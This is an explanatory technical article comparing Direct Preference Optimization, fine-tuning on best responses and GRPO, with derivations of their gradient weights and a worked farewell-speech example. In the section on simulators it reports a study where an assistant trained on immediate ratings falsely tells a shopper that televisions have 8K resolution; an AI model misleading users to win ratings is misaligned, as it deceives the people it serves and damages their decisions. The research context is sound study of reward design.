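# Direct Preference Optimization compared with fine-tuning on the best responses and with group-based policy gradients

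## Three ways to learn from scored responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the best responses, and group-based policy gradients all train a language model on its own text. The model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the high-scoring responses. The methods differ in how they use the scores. SFT trains the model to reproduce only the top-scoring response. DPO takes two responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. A group-based policy gradient weights every response to the prompt by how far its score is above or below the group's average. The most widely used method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

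### Policy, response and reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one of them. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, called the policy in reinforcement learning. The reward is a number that scores one response, and higher is better.

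Reinforcement learning developed around problems with many steps, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, where each action changes the situation for the next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how language-model training usually simplifies this. The whole response counts as one action with one reward, and the next prompt comes from a dataset, regardless of what the model wrote. Even when a reward depends on a long simulated conversation, that conversation can be used only to calculate the reward, so the training method receives just a response and a number.

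A training step changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Because probabilities add up to one, making some responses more probable makes others less probable. A step that only trains the model to imitate a good response doesn't direct this decrease at bad responses in particular, but DPO and GRPO do.

To compare the three methods, suppose a user asks for help with a farewell speech for a colleague. The policy writes four responses, and a simulator generates the conversation that would follow each one. The reward is the quality of the final speech minus a penalty for the time the user spends reading and typing, so it can be negative.

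| Response | What it does | Reward | Best-response SFT | DPO on best and worst | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks how formal the occasion is, then offers an outline | 1.0 | imitates | chosen | raises |
| B | Writes a sound but generic speech, which the user corrects twice | 0.6 | ignores | ignores | raises |
| C | Lists general tips for speakers | 0.3 | ignores | ignores | lowers |
| D | Invents anecdotes; the user gives up after a long exchange | -0.2 | ignores | rejected | lowers |

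Best-response SFT uses only A, DPO uses A and D, and GRPO uses all four. Response C has a positive score, yet GRPO makes it less likely because its score is below the group's average. Unlike the other two methods, GRPO also depends on the size of the scores. If D had scored -5, best-response SFT and DPO would train as before, since A would still be the best and D the worst. GRPO would make C more likely, because the average would have dropped below C's score.

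### Where the reward comes from

A person can read two responses and pick the better one, but this ranks the responses without scoring them, and people are slow. Developers therefore commonly train a reward model, a second network that learns from many such comparisons to score a single response. Reward models make mistakes. In *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the one trained for an experiment on helpful and harmless replies agreed with the human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs. Some developers skip this training and prompt a large general-purpose model to judge responses.

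A verifier is a program that checks a response against a known answer or a test. For example, *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave a response to a mathematics problem a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and -1 if it was not. Such a reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it has only two values and is available only when someone already has the answer or can write the test.

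A simulator plays out what follows from a response and computes the reward from the outcome, which may be a physical result, a person's behaviour or a reader's prediction. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025), the policy writes a construction program for a machine, and a physics engine runs the machine. In the movement task, the reward is the distance the machine travels, or zero if the design is invalid. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model to play the user for the next few turns of a conversation, and then scores the conversation. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), one model reads another's written reasoning and predicts how that other model would answer an altered version of the question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

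A simulator is attractive because it scores a response by its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it, but an assistant trained on immediate ratings claims that two of them do. The customer may well leave happy and regret it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue that an immediate rating is a forecast, and that the assistant's own words influence it. They therefore simulate the purchase and what the customer then finds out, and collect the rating only after that. Wu and colleagues report a similar reversal in a programming task. A judge of helpfulness preferred a complete-looking answer built on unconfirmed assumptions, while simulated continuations gave a higher reward to a response that first asked the user what they wanted. Both projects use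 a language model as the simulator, so the consequences are still only predictions.

Simulation also takes a lot of computation, since each score requires a run. A simulated person may reply differently next time, so one run gives only one sample of the reward, and the goal is to estimate the average over all the ways the conversation could go. Wu and colleagues limit the computation by simulating only a few turns ahead. They found that two turns balanced the gains against the computation required.

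Discarding responses does not save any of this money. Best-response SFT trains on one response out of four, but it has to score all four to find the best, so it pays for four runs. The cost depends mainly on the number of responses sampled. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a reward model. Replacing the reward model with a simulator, and running it three times per response to average out the randomness, would take 192 simulated conversations per prompt.

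### Offline and online training

In offline training, the starting model writes all the responses and the scorer scores them once, before training begins, so the dataset is fixed. In online training, the current policy keeps writing new responses, which are scored and used in the next step. Early in training this makes little difference, because the policy still writes much as the starting model did. The difference grows later, as *DeepSeekMath* points out, when the old responses no longer resemble what the policy would write.

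DPO began as an offline method and GRPO is an online one, but a training signal doesn't have to be used with the kind of data it started with. Wu and colleagues trained both an offline and an online version of DPO. RAFT repeatedly samples a fresh batch from the current model and fine-tunes on the best responses. An experiment that compares offline DPO with GRPO therefore changes both the data and the weighting, and if GRPO does better, the fresh data may account for as much of the difference as the weighting.

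Online training with a simulator requires new simulator runs at every step. Liang and colleagues avoided this by running their simulator only on a fixed set of interactions, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They used these comparisons directly for DPO. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and used it to score the new responses. This takes much less computation but adds a second layer of approximation, because the reward model predicts the judgments of a judge who has seen a simulated outcome.

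### The reference model and KL divergence

A reward only approximates what the developer wants, and a policy that trains on it for long enough can drift into producing text for which the scores mean little. Developers usually limit this drift with a reference model, a frozen copy of the model, typically from before training.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It can be estimated by drawing many responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each response to the reference model's. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. The divergence rises sharply if the policy starts to write something the reference model would almost never write, but dropping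 something the reference model often writes increases it fairly little.

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), limiting the policy's divergence from the reference model keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, so that the policy does not collapse onto one high-scoring answer. GRPO, as defined in *DeepSeekMath*, includes a penalty on this divergence, with a coefficient of 0.04 in that paper's training run. Standard DPO needs the reference model's probabilities to compute its loss. Best-response SFT needs no reference model, although Dong and colleagues offer an optional version that lowers each response's reward according to its distance from the initial model before selecting the best response.

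### Origins

Imitating a model's own best outputs is the oldest of the three ideas. Anthony and colleagues described expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on the board game Hex. A slow tree search finds good moves with help from a neural network, the network learns to imitate those moves, and the improved network then guides a better search. In April 2023, Dong and colleagues published RAFT, a similar loop for language models that replaces the search with sampling many responses and keeping the best. A month later, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, keeps the reinforcement-learning loop. It needs fewer resources than its predecessor, Proximal Policy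 Optimization (PPO), because it uses the group's average reward instead of training a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. The method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, and by 2025 Xiong and colleagues were complaining that many projects used it by default, often without justification.

### What the names cover

"Rejection-sampling fine-tuning" (RFT) refers to two different rules. One keeps the single best response to each prompt. The original form of RAFT does this, as does Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which calls it rejection sampling. The other rule keeps every response that meets a set standard. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and kept every correct one that used a different list of equations.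 For a model with 7 billion parameters, about 53 of the 100 were correct, and about five of those were distinct. *B-STaR* (2024) instead uses a reward threshold that the developer can tune.

For the farewell speech, a threshold of 0.5 would keep A and B. The two rules differ most on very hard and very easy prompts. If every response is poor, best-response SFT still trains on one of them, while a threshold drops the prompt. If every response is good, a threshold keeps them all. Lambert describes another variant, which ranks the responses to all prompts together and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In his example of five prompts with four responses each, the top five include two responses to one prompt and none to another.

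People probably began to confuse RAFT with RFT because they used verifiers. When a reward has only two values, all the correct responses tie for best, so Xiong and colleagues, who follow the RAFT definition, train on every correct response. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, define RFT as training on correct answers and cite both RAFT and the work of Yuan and colleagues for it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) still uses "RFT" for two different recipes, one that keeps all eligible solutions and one that keeps only the solution the verifier rates best. Simulators that return graded scores seldom produce ties, so the choice between these rules changes the training data.

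DPO requires a prompt and two ranked responses, but its definition doesn't specify how to choose those two from a larger group. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the model writes only two responses per prompt, and people say which they prefer. Pairing the highest scorer with the lowest is a common addition to the method, and *DCRM* (2025) calls it conventional. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of LLM-jp-4 sampled four responses per prompt, had a judge model score them, and paired the top with the bottom. In the helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and led the bottom score by at least 2, and neither response was more than one and a half times as long as the other.

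Four responses with different scores allow six ordered pairs, and DPO can train on any of them. A weak result for DPO on best-worst pairs may therefore be due to the choice of pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) discusses an alternative, which is to pair the best response with a random one from the rest. *Q-Reflector* (2026) pairs responses that reach the right verdict with responses to the same input that reach the wrong one, so it needs no ranking. It samples five responses per input and gets no pair when all five are right or all five are wrong. Its 880 training inputs yielded 559 pairs. Pairs can also be ordered without scores. Lambert cites two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

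## What the mathematics says about the three signals

SFT, DPO and GRPO all change the policy by small gradient steps, and the steps share one building block. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A training step adds up these directions for the sampled responses, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$:

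$$\text{step}\;\propto\;\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

A positive weight makes a response more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. The three methods differ mainly in how they set these weights.

### The optimum that DPO aims for

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from an objective that earlier work on human feedback had optimised with reinforcement learning. The policy should earn a high average reward while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

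$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. The problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Some algebra turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

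Suppose the four responses to the farewell-speech request were the only possible ones and the reference model gave each a probability of 25%.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 25% | 41% | 98.1% |
| B | 0.6 | 25% | 27% | 1.8% |
| C | 0.3 | 25% | 20% | 0.1% |
| D | -0.2 | 25% | 12% | under 0.1% |

According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. With rewards on this scale, these values put nearly all the probability on the best response.

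A real language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the log-ratio of the two probabilities, and the first term is the same for every response to the prompt. This term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

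### From comparisons to a loss

DPO needs a link between rewards and choices, and it takes one from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. In this model, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With the rewards in the example, a judge would prefer A to D about 77% of the time and A to B about 60% of the time. Replacing each reward with its log-ratio gives the probability of a choice in terms of policies alone. DPO then treats the policy in training as if it were $\pi^*$ and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

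$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio for the policy in training, $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The margin $m$ is the reward gap that the policy's own probabilities imply. Differentiating the loss gives the training step:

$$-\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

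DPO gives the chosen response the weight $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and the rejected response the same weight with a minus sign. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin $m$ is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. With $\beta=0.1$, the first weights are $+0.05$ and $-0.05$. Their magnitude shrinks to about 0.027 at a margin of 1 and about 0.005 at a margin of 3. If the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a margin of $-1$, the magnitude is about 0.073. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without the factor $\sigma(-m)$ could make the model degenerate.

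Only the differences between rewards for the same prompt matter, so adding the same amount to all of them changes neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy. For example, if a simulator scores every response to a difficult request two points too low, DPO's result is the same.

The derivation also assumes that the choices are noisy, which is not true of best-worst pairs from a simulator. A developer who ranks responses by score always labels A as chosen, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model D would win 23% of the comparisons. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ then keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so it has no minimum at the true reward gap of 1.2 or at any other finite margin. The policy's final distance from the reference model therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on $\beta$. A developer could restore the assumption by drawing the label at random,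 with A chosen 77% of the time, but the training data would be noisier.

DPO can also use more than two responses. Rafailov and colleagues give a version for complete rankings, built on the Plackett-Luce model, in which a judge picks the best of the whole set, then the best of the remainder, and so on. For the ranking A, B, C, D and $\beta=0.1$, the first weights are about $+0.075$, $+0.042$, $-0.008$ and $-0.108$. This version uses the order of all four responses but still doesn't use the sizes of the reward gaps.

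### Best-response SFT

Best-response SFT has the simplest loss of the three:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$$

Fine-tuning on the best response gives that response weight 1 and the others weight 0. The weight stays at 1 however probable the response becomes, although the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

With enough prompts, a model that minimises this loss learns to write what a person would get by drawing $N$ responses from the starting model and keeping the best. That target has a known distance from the starting model. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

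$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best of }N\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The divergence equals the bound if no two responses tie, and is smaller if responses tie or repeat. The bound is 0.64 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for $N=4$, 1.84 for $N=16$, and 3.17 for $N=64$. In the toy example with only four possible responses, the best of four draws is A 68% of the time, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.4%, a distribution 0.59 nats from the starting model. Sampling 64 responses instead of 4 takes 16 times as many samples but moves the target only about five times as far from the starting model.

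The bound holds for the target but is not guaranteed to hold for a trained network. A network trained for many epochs on one response per prompt can memorise those responses and overshoot the target. The distances can also accumulate over repeated rounds, as in RAFT.

SFT also lacks the restraint that the reference model gives DPO. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain this by deriving the SFT loss from the problem of matching an expert's behaviour while staying close to a base model. With total variation as the measure of mismatch, they get the SFT loss plus a term with the reference model's log-probability. That term doesn't depend on the policy, so it vanishes from the gradient. They conclude that SFT learns an implicit reward just as DPO does. One step of the derivation is loose, because it replaces a function with the identity, which is valid only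 for values between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and a log-ratio has no such limits. Their practical suggestion, to lower the learning rate during SFT so that the model moves less, doesn't depend on that step. When they did this and then ran DPO, win rates on a test of instruction following were up to 6 percentage points higher.

### GRPO's advantage, clipping and penalty

GRPO samples $G$ responses to a prompt from a recent snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and turns each reward into an advantage:

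$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ is its standard deviation. Every token of a response gets the same advantage. For token $t$ of response $i$, GRPO then computes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the snapshot. The clip function replaces a ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the limit it has crossed. GRPO averages these values over the tokens of each response, then over the responses, and maximises the result.

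Clipping limits how much the policy can learn from one batch. With $\epsilon=0.2$, training stops raising the probability of a token in a good response once the token is 20% more likely than it was under the snapshot, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad response once it is 20% less likely. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) write the two cases in *When Right Meets Wrong* as $A\min(\rho,1+\epsilon)$ for a positive advantage and $A\max(\rho,1-\epsilon)$ for a negative one. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, neither limit applies, and the gradient can move it back.

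$D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty against the reference model, which is usually much older than the snapshot. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it for each token as $q-\log q-1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

At the first step after sampling, every $\rho$ equals 1 and clipping has no effect, so the weight on a response is its advantage, apart from the averaging over tokens. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) uses this simplification for its theory. The version above averages within each response first, so a token in a 400-token response counts a quarter as much as a token in a 100-token response. Another common implementation divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives long responses more influence.

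Subtracting the mean reduces noise without changing the goal, thanks to an identity that matters again below. If a policy samples its own responses, the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Pushing all of a policy's own samples up or down by the same amount therefore has no effect on average, so a constant baseline cancels. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which multiplies the average step by $1-1/G$ but doesn't change its direction. Dividing by $s$, however, changes how much each prompt counts. Li and colleagues also point out that the mean is no longer the least noisy baseline once the policy has moved away from the model that generated the samples. A policy tends to give more probability to correct answers as it trains, and they found that the correlation between probability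 and correctness rose steadily in both models they trained.

### The weights in the four-response example

In the farewell-speech example, the mean reward is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.438. The last column below shows the advantages if A had scored 10 instead of 1.

| Response | Reward | Best-response SFT | DPO, first step, β = 0.1 | GRPO | GRPO if A scores 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
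| A | 1.0 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.31 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.40 | -0.49 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | -0.29 | -0.56 |
| D | -0.2 | 0 | -0.05 | -1.43 | -0.68 |

Only the pattern within a column means anything, because developers choose a separate learning rate for each method.

The extreme score again does not affect SFT or DPO. Under GRPO, it causes B to be discouraged instead of encouraged, and D to be discouraged half as strongly. A's own advantage rises little, because no advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for four responses. An extreme score therefore mainly changes how GRPO treats the other responses. This is sensible if A really is that much better, since the policy should produce more of A at the expense of B. But if the 10 came from a fault in the simulator, GRPO trains the policy to avoid B even though it is a sound answer.

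Multiplying every reward by ten would not change any of the columns. GRPO uses relative gaps, so the units of the simulator's score don't affect it. They do affect DPO's original objective, where $\beta$ sets how much reward offsets one unit of divergence.

### What DPO's loss leaves free

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, and many pairs of probabilities give the same margin. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 15. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If both log-probabilities fall instead, by 5 for the chosen response and 25 for the rejected one, the margin and the loss are the same, but the policy has become about 150 times less likely to write the chosen response.

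Razin and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. The loss function does not determine where the displaced probability goes. It may go to B, which would be harmless, or to text that no one has scored. In their example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

In a neural network all responses share parameters, and two answers to the same prompt often share most of their words, so a training step that makes D less likely can also make A less likely. If each response had a parameter of its own, the step would raise A and lower D, as the gradient formula seems to imply. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that training leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the response appears in none of the pairs. This cannot hold in general when responses share parameters.

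The usual remedy is to add an imitation term for the chosen response:

$$L=L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

The chosen response now has weight $\beta\sigma(-m)+\lambda$ and the rejected response still has $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the weights start at $+0.10$ and $-0.05$. As the margin grows, they approach $+0.05$ and 0, so the combined loss shifts from contrasting the two responses to best-response SFT with a smaller learning rate. It also brings back the choice of how strongly to imitate the chosen response, which the contrast was meant to settle.

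GRPO also lowers the probability of some responses and can shift that probability to other text, but it keeps sampling new responses. If bad text becomes more likely, it appears in a later group, gets a low score and receives a negative weight. Online DPO has the same protection but offline DPO does not, so the protection comes more from fresh data than from GRPO's weights.

### When DPO turns into SFT

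The identity for a policy's own samples leads to the first formal link between the methods. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* considers pairs in which the chosen response comes from a fixed set of good answers and the rejected response is a fresh, random sample from the current policy. Early in training the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to one half, so the average step is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big)$$

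The second term is zero, which leaves SFT on the chosen responses. The full theorem keeps one more term, and the gradient is then approximately that of the SFT loss plus $\beta/2$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. In this case, DPO trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model.

An experiment in the same paper supports the theorem. It compared this form of online DPO with further SFT on the same chosen responses, starting both from an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, SFT scored 18.7% and DPO 19.0% with one dataset, and 35.8% and 37.6% with a larger one. Across the two datasets and five tests, DPO scored higher in nine of ten comparisons, usually by less than a point.

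The theorem assumes that $\beta$ is small and that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws. The approximation actually requires a small margin, which is $\beta$ times a difference of log-ratios. For long responses that difference can reach dozens of nats, so the margin can be large even at $\beta=0.1$. Best-worst pairs violate the independence assumption because the rejected response is selected for its low score. The average gradient over a policy's worst samples is not zero, so contrasting the best response with the worst can teach the policy something that imitating the best alone does not.

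Independence also lies behind a second result in the paper, which gives the policy that minimises DPO's loss:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$, and DPO has the same target as SFT. The paper interprets this as a sign that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. At the usual values of $\beta$, the limit is looser than this suggests. Suppose the chosen response in the toy example is the best of four draws, which is A 68% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power and puts more than 99.9% of the probability on A. Although DPO cannot discover a response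 better than any in its data, its target can give the best one a much higher probability than it has in the data.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique optimum for a finite set of responses and general preferences, but finds no explicit formula for it, only an equation that the optimum must satisfy. This is compatible with the explicit formula for independent draws, which exists because those draws produce choices that follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. Neither result gives a usable target for best-worst pairs labelled by score, where the margin can grow without limit.

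### GRPO as a sum of comparisons

GRPO gives each response its own weight and never forms a pair, yet its step can be rewritten in pairs. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove this for rewards of 0 and 1 without clipping. If a group of $K$ responses has $m$ correct and $n$ incorrect ones, the GRPO step is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\times\text{average over all correct-incorrect pairs of }\big(\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

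The bracket is the same contrast that appears in DPO's gradient. The factor in front of it is 0.5 when two of four answers are correct, 0.43 when one is, and zero when none are, so a group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the gradient. For rewards of this kind, the factor is also the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses that fact to compare three variants. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

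Li and colleagues show that the GRPO objective keeps its pairwise form under clipping. It becomes the average, over all correct-incorrect pairs, of the difference between their clipped probability ratios. When clipping stops the gradient for one member of a pair, only the other member contributes to the update. Li and colleagues see a missed opportunity in this structure, because the failed attempts are not part of the model's input when it learns from the successful ones. They added the failed attempts to the input during training, which raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

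Simulators usually return graded scores, and the same algebra covers them:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)=\frac{1}{G^2 s}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x)\big)$$

GRPO compares every response with every other and weights each comparison by the reward gap. The four responses in the farewell speech example form six pairs, with gaps that add up to 3.9. The best-worst pair, A and D, accounts for 1.2 of this, or 31%. Training with DPO on that pair uses the most heavily weighted comparison and drops the other five.

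The formula also explains why B changed sign when A's reward rose to 10. GRPO still favours B over C by 0.3 and over D by 0.8, but it now favours A over B by 9.4, which is more than the other two margins combined.

### GRPO with two responses

With two responses in the group, the sum has a single pair, and GRPO comes very close to DPO. The mean is halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are always $+1$ and $-1$, whether the rewards are 1.0 and -0.2 or 1.0 and 0.99. DPO also doesn't use the size of the gap, and its first step on the pair is in the same direction as GRPO's.

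*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds on this similarity. In its experiments, GRPO performed on par with two responses per prompt and with sixteen, although developers had generally assumed that it needs a large group to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the rewards well. The smaller groups used one eighth as many responses overall and cut training time by more than 70%. The paper's explanation is that a larger group reduces the noise in the estimate of the contrast without changing what GRPO estimates.

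For right-or-wrong rewards, this is true of the direction of the average step for a given prompt, but group size still affects how much the prompt counts. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, two-response GRPO gives the average contrast a weight of $p(1-p)$, the same weight it has in the gradient of the success rate. A very large group gives it a weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives hard prompts relatively more weight. With two responses per group, a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time gets about 19% of the weight of a prompt it solves half the time. With sixteen, it gets about 32%. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, also warns that two responses give little signal when success is rare. At a success rate of 5%, only 9.5% of pairs contain both a right and a wrong answer, compared with 56% of groups of sixteen.

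For graded rewards, using only two responses per group changes even the direction of the update. Two-response GRPO counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so it trains the policy to beat another sample from itself as often as possible. This favors a response that usually wins by a little but occasionally fails badly, even though such a response may lower the average reward. A developer whose simulator measures the size of a failure would lose that information by cutting the group to two.

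Other experiments on group size are only partly relevant. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), GRPO finished at 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% on a programming benchmark with groups of 8, 12 and 16. Size made no visible difference in that range, but the study didn't test groups of two. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) tested groups of two, but with a different contrastive method for search agents. After the same number of training steps, accuracy was 28.6% with two samples, 32.4% with four and 34.9% with sixteen. That method ranks positions within the text by the model's uncertainty, and a small sample gives it fewer positions to rank. The result therefore doesn't contradict *It Takes Two*, though it suggests that the finding may not extend to every method that learns from contrasts.

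### Whether GRPO and DPO are the same method

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent, despite the subtitle of *It Takes Two*, "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". The proof happens to use the same four rewards as the farewell speech example. In a group that contains only A and B, their advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, a difference of 2. In the group of four, the difference is about 0.91 (Gaikwad gets 0.89 by rounding the standard deviation). The pressure to prefer A therefore depends on the other responses in the group, even though the rewards of A and B stay the same, whereas the DPO margin for a pair depends only on the two responses and the prompt.

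Gaikwad's proof is part of a comparison of 33 training objectives. An algorithm reduces each objective to a standard form if it can, and two objectives count as equivalent if their forms match. Ten of the 33, including DPO, share one form. GRPO has no standard form because its pair weights vary with the group. In Gaikwad's example, this variation comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the difference between A and B would be 0.4 in both groups, although the weight on B alone would still change from negative to positive.

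These results are compatible. The pairwise formula describes one GRPO step within one group and allows the weights to depend on everything in that group, as Gaikwad shows they do. A group of two contains no other responses, so the objection doesn't arise when the group size stays at two, and GRPO then closely resembles DPO without being identical to it. Roitman writes two-response GRPO as a DPO-style loss in which the recent snapshot replaces the reference model. GRPO thus measures progress from a snapshot that keeps changing, while standard DPO measures it from a fixed reference model and reduces the weight of a pair as the policy learns it.

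The theorem of Truong and colleagues shows that DPO and GRPO both add up contrasts of the same kind with positive weights. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that DPO keeps the same optimisation direction as GRPO and saves the computation needed for repeated sampling. Two sums of the same vectors can point in different directions if the weights differ, and DPO on a best-worst pair gives most of the contrasts a weight of zero.

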